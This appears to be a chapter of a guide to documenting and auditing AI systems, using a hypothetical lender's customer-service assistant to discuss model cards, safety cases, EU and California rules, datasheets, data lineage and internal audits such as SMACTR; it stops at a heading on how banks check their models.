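In 2019, the US and German car industries replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that gives the most weight to severity. The lender could use a simpler rule and require a safeguard and a test for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. The list of failures is probably more useful than the scores. It mainly misses failures that nobody on the team thought of, including those that need two things to go wrong at once.

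### The model card

A model's developer writes its model card, which helps other teams or firms decide whether the model suits their purpose. The lender rents its model, so it can't check most of the card's claims. The card also covers only the model, so it may report good results on general reasoning tests, but it won't contain the failure rate for questions about this lender's payment plans.

A card becomes outdated when the supplier updates the model, so the lender should record the model version and card date in its own file and retest when either changes.

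The European Union's amendment makes suppliers' duties for high-risk systems more specific. A supplier and the provider that builds on its product must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A firm that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one can become the legal provider, and the original provider must then tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A lender that wants to use a general chatbot to score loan applications should check for such a clause first.

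### The approval record

Before release, an executive or a committee signs an approval record. It should include the exact version of the system, the evidence the approvers saw, the risks that remain, any conditions and any objections from staff. The lender's record might show that the head of consumer lending approved version 14 for one year, that the system gave one wrong answer in 500 tests, and that a compliance officer objected because few of the test questions were in Spanish. If Spanish-speaking customers later receive wrong answers, the lender will know from the record that it had been warned.

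Small changes can make an approval out of date. By December, the team may have edited version 14's prompt nine times, with each edit seeming too small to need a new approval. The assistant may now behave quite differently from the one the executive approved. The record should therefore state which changes cancel the approval and when it expires.

### Safety cases

Some AI developers also write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. At an AI developer, the safety team usually writes the case, and executives use it to decide whether to release a model or continue developing it.

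A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a model can't give a novice meaningful help with making a biological weapon. The team divides this into smaller claims, perhaps that the model lacks certain knowledge and that filters block requests for the rest. It supports each with evidence, such as tests in which experts tried to get help from the model, and states its assumptions, such as that the experts tried as hard as a real attacker would. A risk register can treat each risk separately, but in a safety case the team has to explain why the safeguards together are enough. Critics can also point to the exact step they reject.

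The argument can fail if one of its assumptions is false. A new way around the filters, or a new tool for the model, may undermine a case that was sound a month earlier. Claims that a model cannot do something go out of date especially quickly, because developers keep making models more capable.

A team that starts from the conclusion may also look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. One precaution is to have a separate group write the best case against release.

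### What the law and standards require in writing

| Rule | Who it covers | Main documents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 11 | Providers of high-risk systems | Records of risk management, and technical documentation | Apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A published safety framework, and a report on each new model | In force since January 1, 2026 |
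| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organization that adopts it | An AI policy, risk assessments, impact assessments and a list of controls | Voluntary, with certification available |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organization that adopts it | Guidance on impact assessments | Voluntary, without certification |

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the AI Act's current rule on risk management, which requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Providers must reduce these risks, keep records, and use what they learn from monitoring to update their risk management throughout the system's life. They should first try to remove a risk through design, then control what remains, and inform the firms that use the system.

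Providers must also test the system before release against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. The lender's limit of 1 wrong answer in 500 is one such threshold. But Article 9 contains no numbers and requires only that the remaining risk be "judged acceptable", so a provider could comply with a lax threshold if the authorities accepted its reasons. The article also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

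According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, providers must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to establish under the amended text. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its design choices, the origin of its training data, its accuracy for specific groups of people, the changes made during its life, and the plan for monitoring it. Test reports must be dated and signed by whoever is responsible. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that providers must keep the documentation for ten years. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to preparing it.

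These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A firm that follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard for AI, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest were still in development.

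The delay leaves a large gap for existing systems. If the lender's credit-scoring model is in use before December 2, 2027, the new duties will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A lender that relies on this exemption will still need a good record of changes, because it may have to show that none of them was significant.

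California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, addresses much larger dangers than a wrong answer about a payment plan. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, which covers certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must follow it, review it every year, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments with each new model. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

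ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and an outside body can certify that the organization meets them. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment. Neither standard sets a maximum failure rate, so a certificate shows that the lender has a process for handling risks, but the assistant could still be giving wrong answers. Following either standard does not by itself give a firm the AI Act's presumption of compliance.

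### What developers leave out of model cards

Most evidence on the quality of AI documentation comes from public model cards, because firms rarely publish their risk registers or approval records. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a model card. Those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

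The cards described how developers built their models far more often than how the models could fail. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose and the share with a limitations section fell. Of the limitations sections, 30% discussed flaws in the data and 27% discussed flaws in the model. The evaluation sections tended to give one overall result, which can hide a high failure rate in a small group, such as the lender's customers who cannot pay.

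These figures are now four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 newer cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing needs. Only about 60% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings. Much of the jump in evaluation coverage, from 15% to over 90%, is probably due to differences in which cards the two studies chose and what they counted. Both studies found that cards favour technical detail over warnings.

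Neither study shows whether the cards are accurate. Liang and colleagues searched for keywords, so a misleading limitations section would count as much as an honest one. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes an attempt to judge quality directly. The researchers found this difficult to do reliably, for example when deciding whether a card described a model's scope accurately and clearly. They developed a list of questions to guide their ratings. Reviewers inside a firm have an advantage because they can compare the document with the system.

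Copying is a clearer sign of trouble. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined 450,000 model cards from July 2024 and found that only 14%, or about 64,000, mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had risk sections identical to an earlier card's, which leaves 2,672 distinct sections, or about one for every 170 cards. Some copying is reasonable, because an adapted model can inherit the original's flaws, but the copied text can't describe risks that the adaptation introduced. Many of these cards come from individuals who share models for free, so the figures may be weak evidence about a lender with a compliance department.

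### Whether better risk sections help

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues also built a tool, RiskRAG, that drafts the risk section of a model card. They first worked with 16 developers to establish what a useful section needs. It should identify risks specific to the model, present them clearly, rank them, connect them to real uses and suggest ways to reduce them. The tool searches the 2,672 distinct risk sections and 649 real incidents for relevant material, which a language model turns into a report.

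In one study, 50 developers had to argue for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for the task. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for work in the media industry. Participants gave better reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously when they had the RiskRAG reports.

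This is good evidence that a specific, well-organized risk section is more useful to readers than a typical one. The study had no later harm to measure, so it doesn't show that readers chose safer models. The tool also depends on risks that other people have already reported. It could suggest to the lender that a chatbot may give outdated information, but it wouldn't detect that the page on payment plans is two years old.

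Liang and colleagues tested whether adding documentation affects how often a model is downloaded. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in a comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads grew by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, possibly because the test overlapped with Thanksgiving. The trial suggests that documentation may make a model more popular, but an effective limitations section might reduce downloads by warning off people for whom the model was unsuitable.

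### Box-ticking or reflection

Critics say that risk documents become a box-ticking exercise, and the copied model cards and the Nimrod safety case support this criticism. Incentives often encourage the problem. A product team fills in the form because it can't launch without it. The firm's lawyers may prefer vague wording, because a written record of a specific risk that the firm ignored could be damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

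Defenders reply that writing makes people think. To fill in the register's "threshold" row, somebody at the lender has to decide how many struggling customers the assistant may mislead before the lender stops it, a question she might otherwise never have asked. The argument is plausible, but the experiments with RiskRAG and the impact assessment card don't test it, because both measured what happened when people *read* a better document. If a tool drafts the risk section and the team merely accepts it, readers may benefit while the team skips the thinking. In an extreme case, Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental impact sections in model cards appeared to come automatically from model-building software.

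A firm can check its records for signs of reflection by counting the systems it changed, delayed or dropped because of an assessment. If fifty assessments in a row changed nothing, it seems more likely that they had no influence than that all fifty systems were fine as they were.

The other defense of documents is that they leave evidence, even if the people who wrote them treated the task as a formality. Suppose the lender's register set the monthly limit at 4 wrong answers in May, and someone raised it to 8 in the week after testers found 6. If the register keeps its old versions, an auditor can see what changed, when, and who changed it. Without the register, the lender could claim that 6 had always been acceptable.

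That evidence is only as good as the file's accuracy, which the lender can check by sampling, as it does with answers. A reviewer could draw 20 factual statements at random from the file and check each against the live system, for example whether the assistant still links to the policy page, whether the named owner still works there, or whether the model version is correct. If 5 of the 20 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong statements runs from about 9% to 49%. The estimate is rough, but even 9% would be a good reason to check the rest of the file before relying on it.

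## Tracing the data behind an output, and who answers for it

Staff at the lender can learn from the risk file that the assistant might wrongly deny a payment plan. To find out why it did so on a particular evening in October, they need records of the data behind that answer.

A firm has *data accountability* if it can say where its data came from and on what terms it may use them, link a given output to the data and software versions behind it, and name the person who must correct or delete the data when something is wrong. A firm can have one of these abilities without the others. The lender may know exactly which page an answer came from and still leave the page wrong for months, because the legal and customer support teams each think the other maintains it.

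### Datasheets, lineage and logs

Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) because machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, who may receive it and who maintains it. The lender could write one for the 500 test questions it took from past emails and calls. It should note, for instance, that staff picked the questions by hand, so nobody should use them to estimate how often customers ask about payment plans.

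Unlike a datasheet, which describes a whole dataset, a lineage record follows particular items through the system. Software usually writes this record, noting what each program read and produced, which version ran and when. An *access log* records who viewed or changed the data. A *decision log* records people's decisions, such as a manager's approval to train a model on old conversations, and the reasons for them.

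Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, argue that firms should treat datasets as engineers treat infrastructure. People depend on infrastructure, take it for granted and notice it mainly when it breaks, and those who maintain it get little credit. The researchers, who worked at Google, propose five documents modeled on those of software engineering:

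- a specification of what data the firm needs and for which uses
- a design document that explains how the team will meet those needs
- a diary of decisions made while collecting and labeling the data
- a report on tests of the finished dataset
- a plan for finding and fixing errors and outdated entries

Each document has a named owner. This responds to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody answers for it. Hutchinson and colleagues also want maintainers to log every manual edit in a form people can read and search.

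The paper bases its proposal on an analogy with software and acknowledges that the costs and benefits need more empirical study. The proposal fits less well when a firm retrains its model continuously on new data, because there is no finished dataset to describe. The firm then has to document and test the process that supplies the data.

### Tracing one wrong answer

On October 14, a customer writes that she has lost her job and asks whether she can pay less for a while. The assistant replies that her type of loan has no payment plan, but the lender extended its plan to that type on September 2. The customer complains, and an engineer looks up the assistant's reply.

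| Record | What it contains | What the engineer couldn't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The text, the time and an ID number that all the other records share | Which records belong to this answer |
| Account lookup | The type of loan and the missed payments | Whether the customer qualified for a plan |
| Retrieved document | The payment-plan page, version 6 | Which terms the model received |
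| Document history | Version 7 replaced version 6 on September 2 | Whether those terms were out of date |
| Prompt | Version 14, fifth edit | Whether a change in the instructions caused the error |
| Model | The supplier's version number and the temperature setting | Whether a rerun would test the same model |
| Answer | The text the customer saw, after any filters | What the lender actually told her |

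The assistant's answer came from an old version of the page. The lender's website had shown version 7 since September 2, but the assistant searches its own copy of the pages, which nobody had refreshed since August. The page's owner had done her job, so whoever runs the search copy is responsible for fixing it.

Suppose the log had recorded the page's address but not its version. The engineer would open the page, see the correct terms and conclude that the model had made up its answer. The team might then spend weeks rewriting the prompt while the assistant kept answering customers from the old copy. Asking the assistant the same question again might not reveal the mistake, because someone may have refreshed the copy by then.

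Even a complete log shows what the model received but not which parts it relied on. The engineer can test whether the old page caused the answer by replaying the question 20 times with that page (version 6) and 20 times with the new one (version 7), keeping the prompt and model the same. If the assistant denies the plan 19 times with the old page and never with the new one, the old page is almost certainly the cause. The model's own explanation is much weaker evidence, because it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the answer.

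Staff can also use lineage to trace a faulty page forward to everyone it affected. Between September 2 and October 14, the assistant gave about 28,000 answers to customers who could not pay. If 900 of those answers drew on version 6, staff can read them in about 15 hours, at a minute each, and contact the customers the assistant misled. Without the retrieval log, they would have to read all 28,000, which would take about 470 hours.

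An assistant that takes actions needs a longer record than one that only answers questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this record "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through retrieval, recommendation and decision to the action and its effect, and it includes each time one AI agent hands work to another. If the lender's assistant postpones a payment, the log should record which tool it used, whose permission it acted on and what changed in the account.

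### Training data and rented models

The engineer could trace the answer because the assistant had looked up a document and the system had logged it. If the assistant had instead retrieved nothing and told the customer that lenders rarely offer plans on personal loans, that claim would have come from the model's weights, which training adjusts slightly for each of an enormous number of passages. No log could link the claim to one passage, because it probably has no single source.

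A developer can record which datasets went into each version of a model, but those datasets may still contain trillions of words to search. It can also search the training data for text that matches an answer, as the Allen Institute for AI has let users of its open models do since 2025. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer, and the search may find no match for a claim the model has paraphrased. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but for large models they require a lot of computation and give only approximate results.

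Errors in training data are also harder to correct than errors on a policy page, which the lender can replace in an afternoon. Removing a false claim from a model's weights may require retraining, so most firms would instead add an instruction or a filter and hope that it covers every way of asking the question.

A lender that rents its model can't search the training data, because the supplier holds it and rarely shares it. EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is too general to trace an answer. The lender can ask for contract terms such as a version number with every answer, notice before any change, and a named contact who must investigate faults. For questions with serious consequences, it should probably also require the model to answer from a retrieved document. The model may still misread the document, but the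 lender can find the error by comparing the two.

### Whether datasheets help engineers notice problems

There is little experimental evidence on any of these records. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

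*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, reports one of the few experiments on datasheets. Boyd published the results as a paper in 2021. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers, some of them students, a request from a fictional chain of jewelry stores that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognize repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". They also received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, which would probably make the system less accurate for everyone else. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that disclosed the imbalance and the possibility that people in the photographs had not agreed to their publication.

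The engineers worked for about 25 minutes while talking aloud, and Boyd noted whether they raised an ethical problem without prompting. Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised one, compared with four of the 12 without. Four of those seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. Afterwards, four engineers, all of whom had received the datasheet, suggested replacing the dataset.

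The result is encouraging but weak. If the datasheet made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about 15% of the time. Boyd counted only the problems engineers mentioned, so she may have missed some that they noticed but didn't think relevant to the task. She ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when both groups were probably more alert than usual to racial bias.

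The interviews after the task suggest that the lender could get some of the benefit of a datasheet with less effort by having a colleague ask "What could go wrong with this data?" before each project. All eight engineers who had no datasheet and had raised no concerns unprompted named at least one problem when Boyd questioned them, three of them before she had mentioned ethics. The only engineer who never named a problem had received the datasheet but had not opened it.

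People who create datasets at work are busier and less interested than Boyd, who wrote her datasheet carefully and knew what the problems were. In the 2022 paper *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied 14 practitioners on four teams at one large technology company. The researchers interviewed them, asked them to answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them again.

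Their existing records were scattered across wikis, slides, emails and code, and many preferred to ask a colleague. They mostly wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should use it. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use their data. None connected the questions with preventing harm until the interviewers prompted them. One explained that nobody rewarded them for filling out paperwork.

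Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets, and the conditions were unfavorable. Participants got all the questions in a 15-page document that hadn't been adapted as the inventors of datasheets recommend, and ten of the 14 chose constantly changing data, although datasheets were designed for fixed datasets. Participants still found the exercise useful overall. One team had started documenting where its data came from after building a model on a dataset of unknown origin, which then proved unusable. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organizations that found documentation to be among their biggest challenges, so the difficulty extends beyond one company.

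Participants wanted software to fill in the answers for them. That makes sense for facts such as dates, sources and version numbers, which people forget to update. But Heger and colleagues warn that automating the answers conflicts with the aim of making people reflect. The lender could automate the factual questions and have someone who plans to use the dataset ask its creator the rest in person.

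### How many firms can trace their outputs

In a survey by DigiCert, 47% of respondents said their organizations could not fully trace AI decisions to the models and source data behind them. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) reports that DigiCert surveyed 1,001 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in May. DigiCert sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

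The true share may nonetheless be higher than 47%. If "source data" includes training data, hardly any firm that rents a model can trace its decisions fully. Many of the other respondents were probably thinking only of documents their systems look up, or had never tried to trace a decision. The lender can test its own tracing by drawing 20 old answers at random and asking the team to produce the complete record for each within a day. Even if the team succeeds with all 20, the rate of untraceable answers could be as high as 14%, but the test takes little work and a single failure would show which record is missing.

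### Data that spread through Facebook

A company with excellent engineers can still lose track of its data. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data, Or Where* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reported on a leaked document by privacy engineers at Facebook, which Meta owns. They wrote it in 2021 as an internal warning, according to ACS's *Facebook has lost control of your data*. The engineers compared user data to ink poured from a bottle into a lake, which nobody can put back once it has spread.

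They wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data", so it could not confidently promise regulators that "we will not use X data for Y purpose", as FlowingData (2022) quotes them. The concern had a precedent, since Facebook had once used for advertising the phone numbers that people supplied to secure their accounts, according to the Vice article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Does Not Know What It Does With Users' Data*. IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data* reports that a company spokesperson called it "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the document that Facebook could not comply with privacy rules.

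The document concerned user data in general and did not show that the company had broken a law. It is still unusually good evidence, because the engineers were writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The lender faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If it promises that what customers write about a lost job will never affect their credit scores, it has to know every system that copies those conversations.

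Meta has since built much of what the engineers found missing. Meta (2024) described Policy Zones, which controls in real time which purposes data can flow to, reducing the company's reliance on people checking individual points. Meta (2025) described a system that discovers data flows across the company, and Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) extended the account to generative AI. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, by two Meta employees, Jha and Aydin, describes a map of these flows with billions of links. These accounts all come from Meta or its employees, and outsiders can't tell from them how many flows the map misses.

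### Apple Card decisions under review

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that Apple Card had offered him 20 times as much credit as his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry.

The department could re-examine those decisions because the records existed. US rules require lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and the information used to judge them, for 25 months. The department analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reviewed individual complaints. For the complaints, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as income, debt and credit history. In March 2021, the department reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women.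 Spouses who shared finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

The department did criticize the bank's customer service and transparency. Customers who asked why they received so little credit had not got a clear answer, which added to the suspicion of bias. Records that only a regulator can obtain may eventually clear a firm, but they are little help to customers who want a prompt explanation.

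A lender's credit model receives a fixed list of facts and returns a decision, so an investigator can compare thousands of applicants with similar finances. An AI assistant receives and returns free text, so the investigator would first have to decide which conversations are comparable.

### What the EU requires

Articles 10 and 12 of the AI Act will apply to high-risk systems such as the lender's credit-scoring model, on the delayed timetable. Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a model. Their data management must cover the data's origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, labeling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data measure. They must also look for biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. These requirements resemble the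 questions in a datasheet, although the law doesn't require that format.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use and the database searched. A provider of a credit-scoring model must work out for itself which events matter. It could log every decision but omit the version of a data source, and that gap would have misled the lender's engineer.

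### Orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order and paid $1.5 million over an app that the FTC said had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its facial-recognition system and the models built on them.

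The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. All three cases ended in settlements, so it's unclear how far a court would let the FTC go if a company contested the case.

How much a firm under such an order has to delete depends on its lineage records. Suppose the lender has trained four versions of a model on customer conversations, and the last two included conversations from people who had opted out. If its records show which conversations went into each version, it can delete the last two and go back to the second version. Otherwise it may have to delete all four, because it can't show that any version was trained without those conversations. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend tight control over dataset sharing from the start, because a firm that has shared a dataset can't be sure of deleting every copy.

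### Keeping records and keeping less

Records that help engineers trace an answer may also contain customers' personal data. EU data-protection law allows firms to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can often have their data erased. There are exceptions to this right, such as when a firm needs the records to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs may be too short for an audit. If a lender's AI assistant misled a customer in October, the customer might default in March and complain in June, two months after the lender could have deleted the conversation. But if the lender keeps every conversation for five years, a thief or a curious employee could read all of them.

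The lender can avoid much of this conflict by setting different time limits for different records. The versions of the page, prompt and model contain nothing about the customer, so the lender can keep them for years. It could delete most conversations after a year, and keep those with a confirmed error until it has repaired the fault and settled any claim. Access logs would show whether anyone read the messages without a good reason.

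The hardest item is the link between an answer and a customer. If the lender removes this link, it can still count the 900 answers that drew on the old page, but it can no longer contact the people who received them. If the lender keeps the link, the record is still personal data, even with the name replaced by a number. A reasonable compromise is to store the link separately, let only a few people use it, and keep it for as long as a wrong answer could hurt someone, which for a loan may be several years.

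A firm needs lineage records to delete every copy of a person's data. When the customer asks the lender to erase her messages, copies may be in the reviewers' sample, the AI judge's logs, the set of 500 test questions and last night's backup. The lender should record when it deleted each copy and on whose authority, without repeating what the messages said.

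## The internal audit: who checks, what they examine and how independent they are

By December, the lender has test results, a risk file and records that trace answers to their sources. The people who run the assistant produced most of this material, and compliance staff produced the rest. The board still needs someone outside both groups to check that the material is accurate and that people act on it.

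### SMACTR, stage by stage

The best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from the inside is SMACTR, which Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 and named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates these stages with an invented consulting firm that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Because both cases are hypothetical, they show how an audit could proceed but provide no evidence that it would prevent harm.

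During scoping, auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could affect. The product team gives them its plans and a statement of the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors study similar systems elsewhere and examine this one very little. They then write an ethical review of the proposed use and an assessment of its social impact. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalized groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

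In the mapping stage, auditors record who worked on the system and in what role, interview the engineers, and read the history of earlier versions. They also begin the failure analysis. For the photo booth, they find that the camera may not work for some autistic customers, or for people whose culture treats smiling in photographs differently. The interviews matter because decisions that are sensible on their own can combine badly. At the lender, one team might limit answers to 80 words and another might add a 50-word legal notice, leaving little room to explain a payment plan.

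Next, auditors use a checklist to collect the *artifacts*, the documents that developers should already have produced, such as model cards and datasheets. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the developers to write it or write it themselves, although an auditor who writes a document is badly placed to judge it later.

Auditors should also check the figures they collect. The photo booth's model learned from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The paper describes the collection as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned, but these figures are probably swapped, since light-skinned faces dominate it. An auditor who trusted them could recommend adding more photographs of light-skinned people, who are already overrepresented.

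In the testing stage, auditors try to provoke the failures they listed earlier. They might run the child-abuse tool on profiles of varied families to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with danger. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, reflection, auditors compare the results with the firm's principles and plan with the engineers how to reduce the risks. They file all the documents in a design history and summarize them in a report. The photo booth's developers could retrain the model on more varied faces, ask customers for permission, and leave the automatic trigger off by default. The consulting firm might cancel the child-abuse project.

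SMACTR doesn't cover how a firm decides which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how similar error rates must be across groups, but they don't give a number. The auditors also judge the firm against principles it supplies itself. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) considers it debatable whether such an audit can discover if a system is ethical. For example, a lender whose principles mention accuracy but not hardship could pass the audit even if its assistant misleads its poorest customers.

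### What professional auditors add

SMACTR covers the period before launch, but professional internal auditors also examine systems already in use. At least once a year, the chief audit executive ranks the firm's risks, proposes which areas to examine, and asks the board to approve the plan. This means the head of product can't quietly drop the assistant from the plan. The board also approves a charter that sets out the auditors' right of access.

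Auditors *re-perform* some of the work they examine, repeating it to see whether they get the same result. Suppose that in October the lender's reviewers read 300 answers to customers who could not pay and found 6 failures. An auditor takes those 6 and a random 60 of the 294 answers that the reviewers passed, shuffles them, and judges them without seeing the earlier verdicts. She agrees with the reviewers every time. Even so, at 95% confidence, the reviewers could have missed as many as 12 failures among the 294, which would make the failure rate in the sample 6% instead of 2%. The auditor should read all 300 answers, since that would take only about five hours at a minute each.

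She also checks whether staff took over these questions after reviewers found 6 wrong answers in October. According to the lender's risk register, staff take over whenever reviewers find 4 or more in a month. If staff didn't take over in this case, the safeguard failed even though the reviewers did their job.

Auditors grade their findings by seriousness, report the most serious to the board, and return later to check that the problems have been fixed. A fault that still misleads hundreds of struggling customers a month would get the highest grade, and a missing date on a form the lowest. Without grades, a board given forty findings could spend its time on minor ones.

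### What real audits found

Few firms let outsiders watch an audit of their AI, but the drug company AstraZeneca let Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford observe it for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit against ethical principles. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), they report that the main difficulties were those any large company faces when it tries to change how it works. AstraZeneca had to apply common standards across units that ran their own affairs, decide what the audit covered, get staff to understand and adopt the changes, and measure the results.

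Deciding what the audit should cover is difficult. If the company defines AI broadly enough to include every statistical tool, the auditors will have far too much to examine, while a narrow definition could lead them to miss a simple but dangerous system.

The study could not show whether AstraZeneca's AI did less harm after the audit, because it followed only that company and had no unaudited company for comparison. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research. The study is still useful evidence about the work an audit involves, because much of the earlier literature had concentrated on technical tools, which would not have solved AstraZeneca's main problems.

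Benbouzid and colleagues tested their own audit procedure on two systems from organizations in their research consortium. One was a nearly finished program that recommends settings for a complex safety component, a job engineers used to do by hand. The engineer sees a ranked list of recommendations, chooses one and applies it. The auditors found that the screen did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were or that an expert still had to check them.

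The auditors could not tell whether engineers trusted the list too much, because nobody had logged which settings the engineers chose. They recommended keeping such a log or running trials with the list in a different order. If engineers still choose the top item when a better one is further down, they are relying on the ranking instead of their own judgment. The auditors also asked the developers to write down what performance would be acceptable. They could not examine the original data or all the models from development, because some of this was no longer accessible.

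The other system was the vision software of GARMI, a robot that researchers are developing to assist elderly people. The software monitors the patient's face during rehabilitation exercises, and the robot stops if the software detects an expression of pain. Ethicists had already studied the project closely, but the developers had not yet produced enough records of the data and models for a full audit. The auditors asked the developers to demonstrate that the software complied with EU data-protection law, and left fairness for a later round. The auditors therefore could not establish how reliably the robot recognizes pain, or whether it does so equally well for all patients.

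The audit of the recommendation program came too late for the auditors to see some of the evidence, and the audit of GARMI came too early. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers should start talking early and that audits should be continuous. They also color-coded a diagram of the development stages to show which ones they had audited. The lender's board could ask for a similar diagram, since a clean report means little if the auditors skipped the stage where the risk lies. Both development teams cooperated willingly, so the pilots don't show how the procedure would work with a team that had something to hide.

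### How banks check their models

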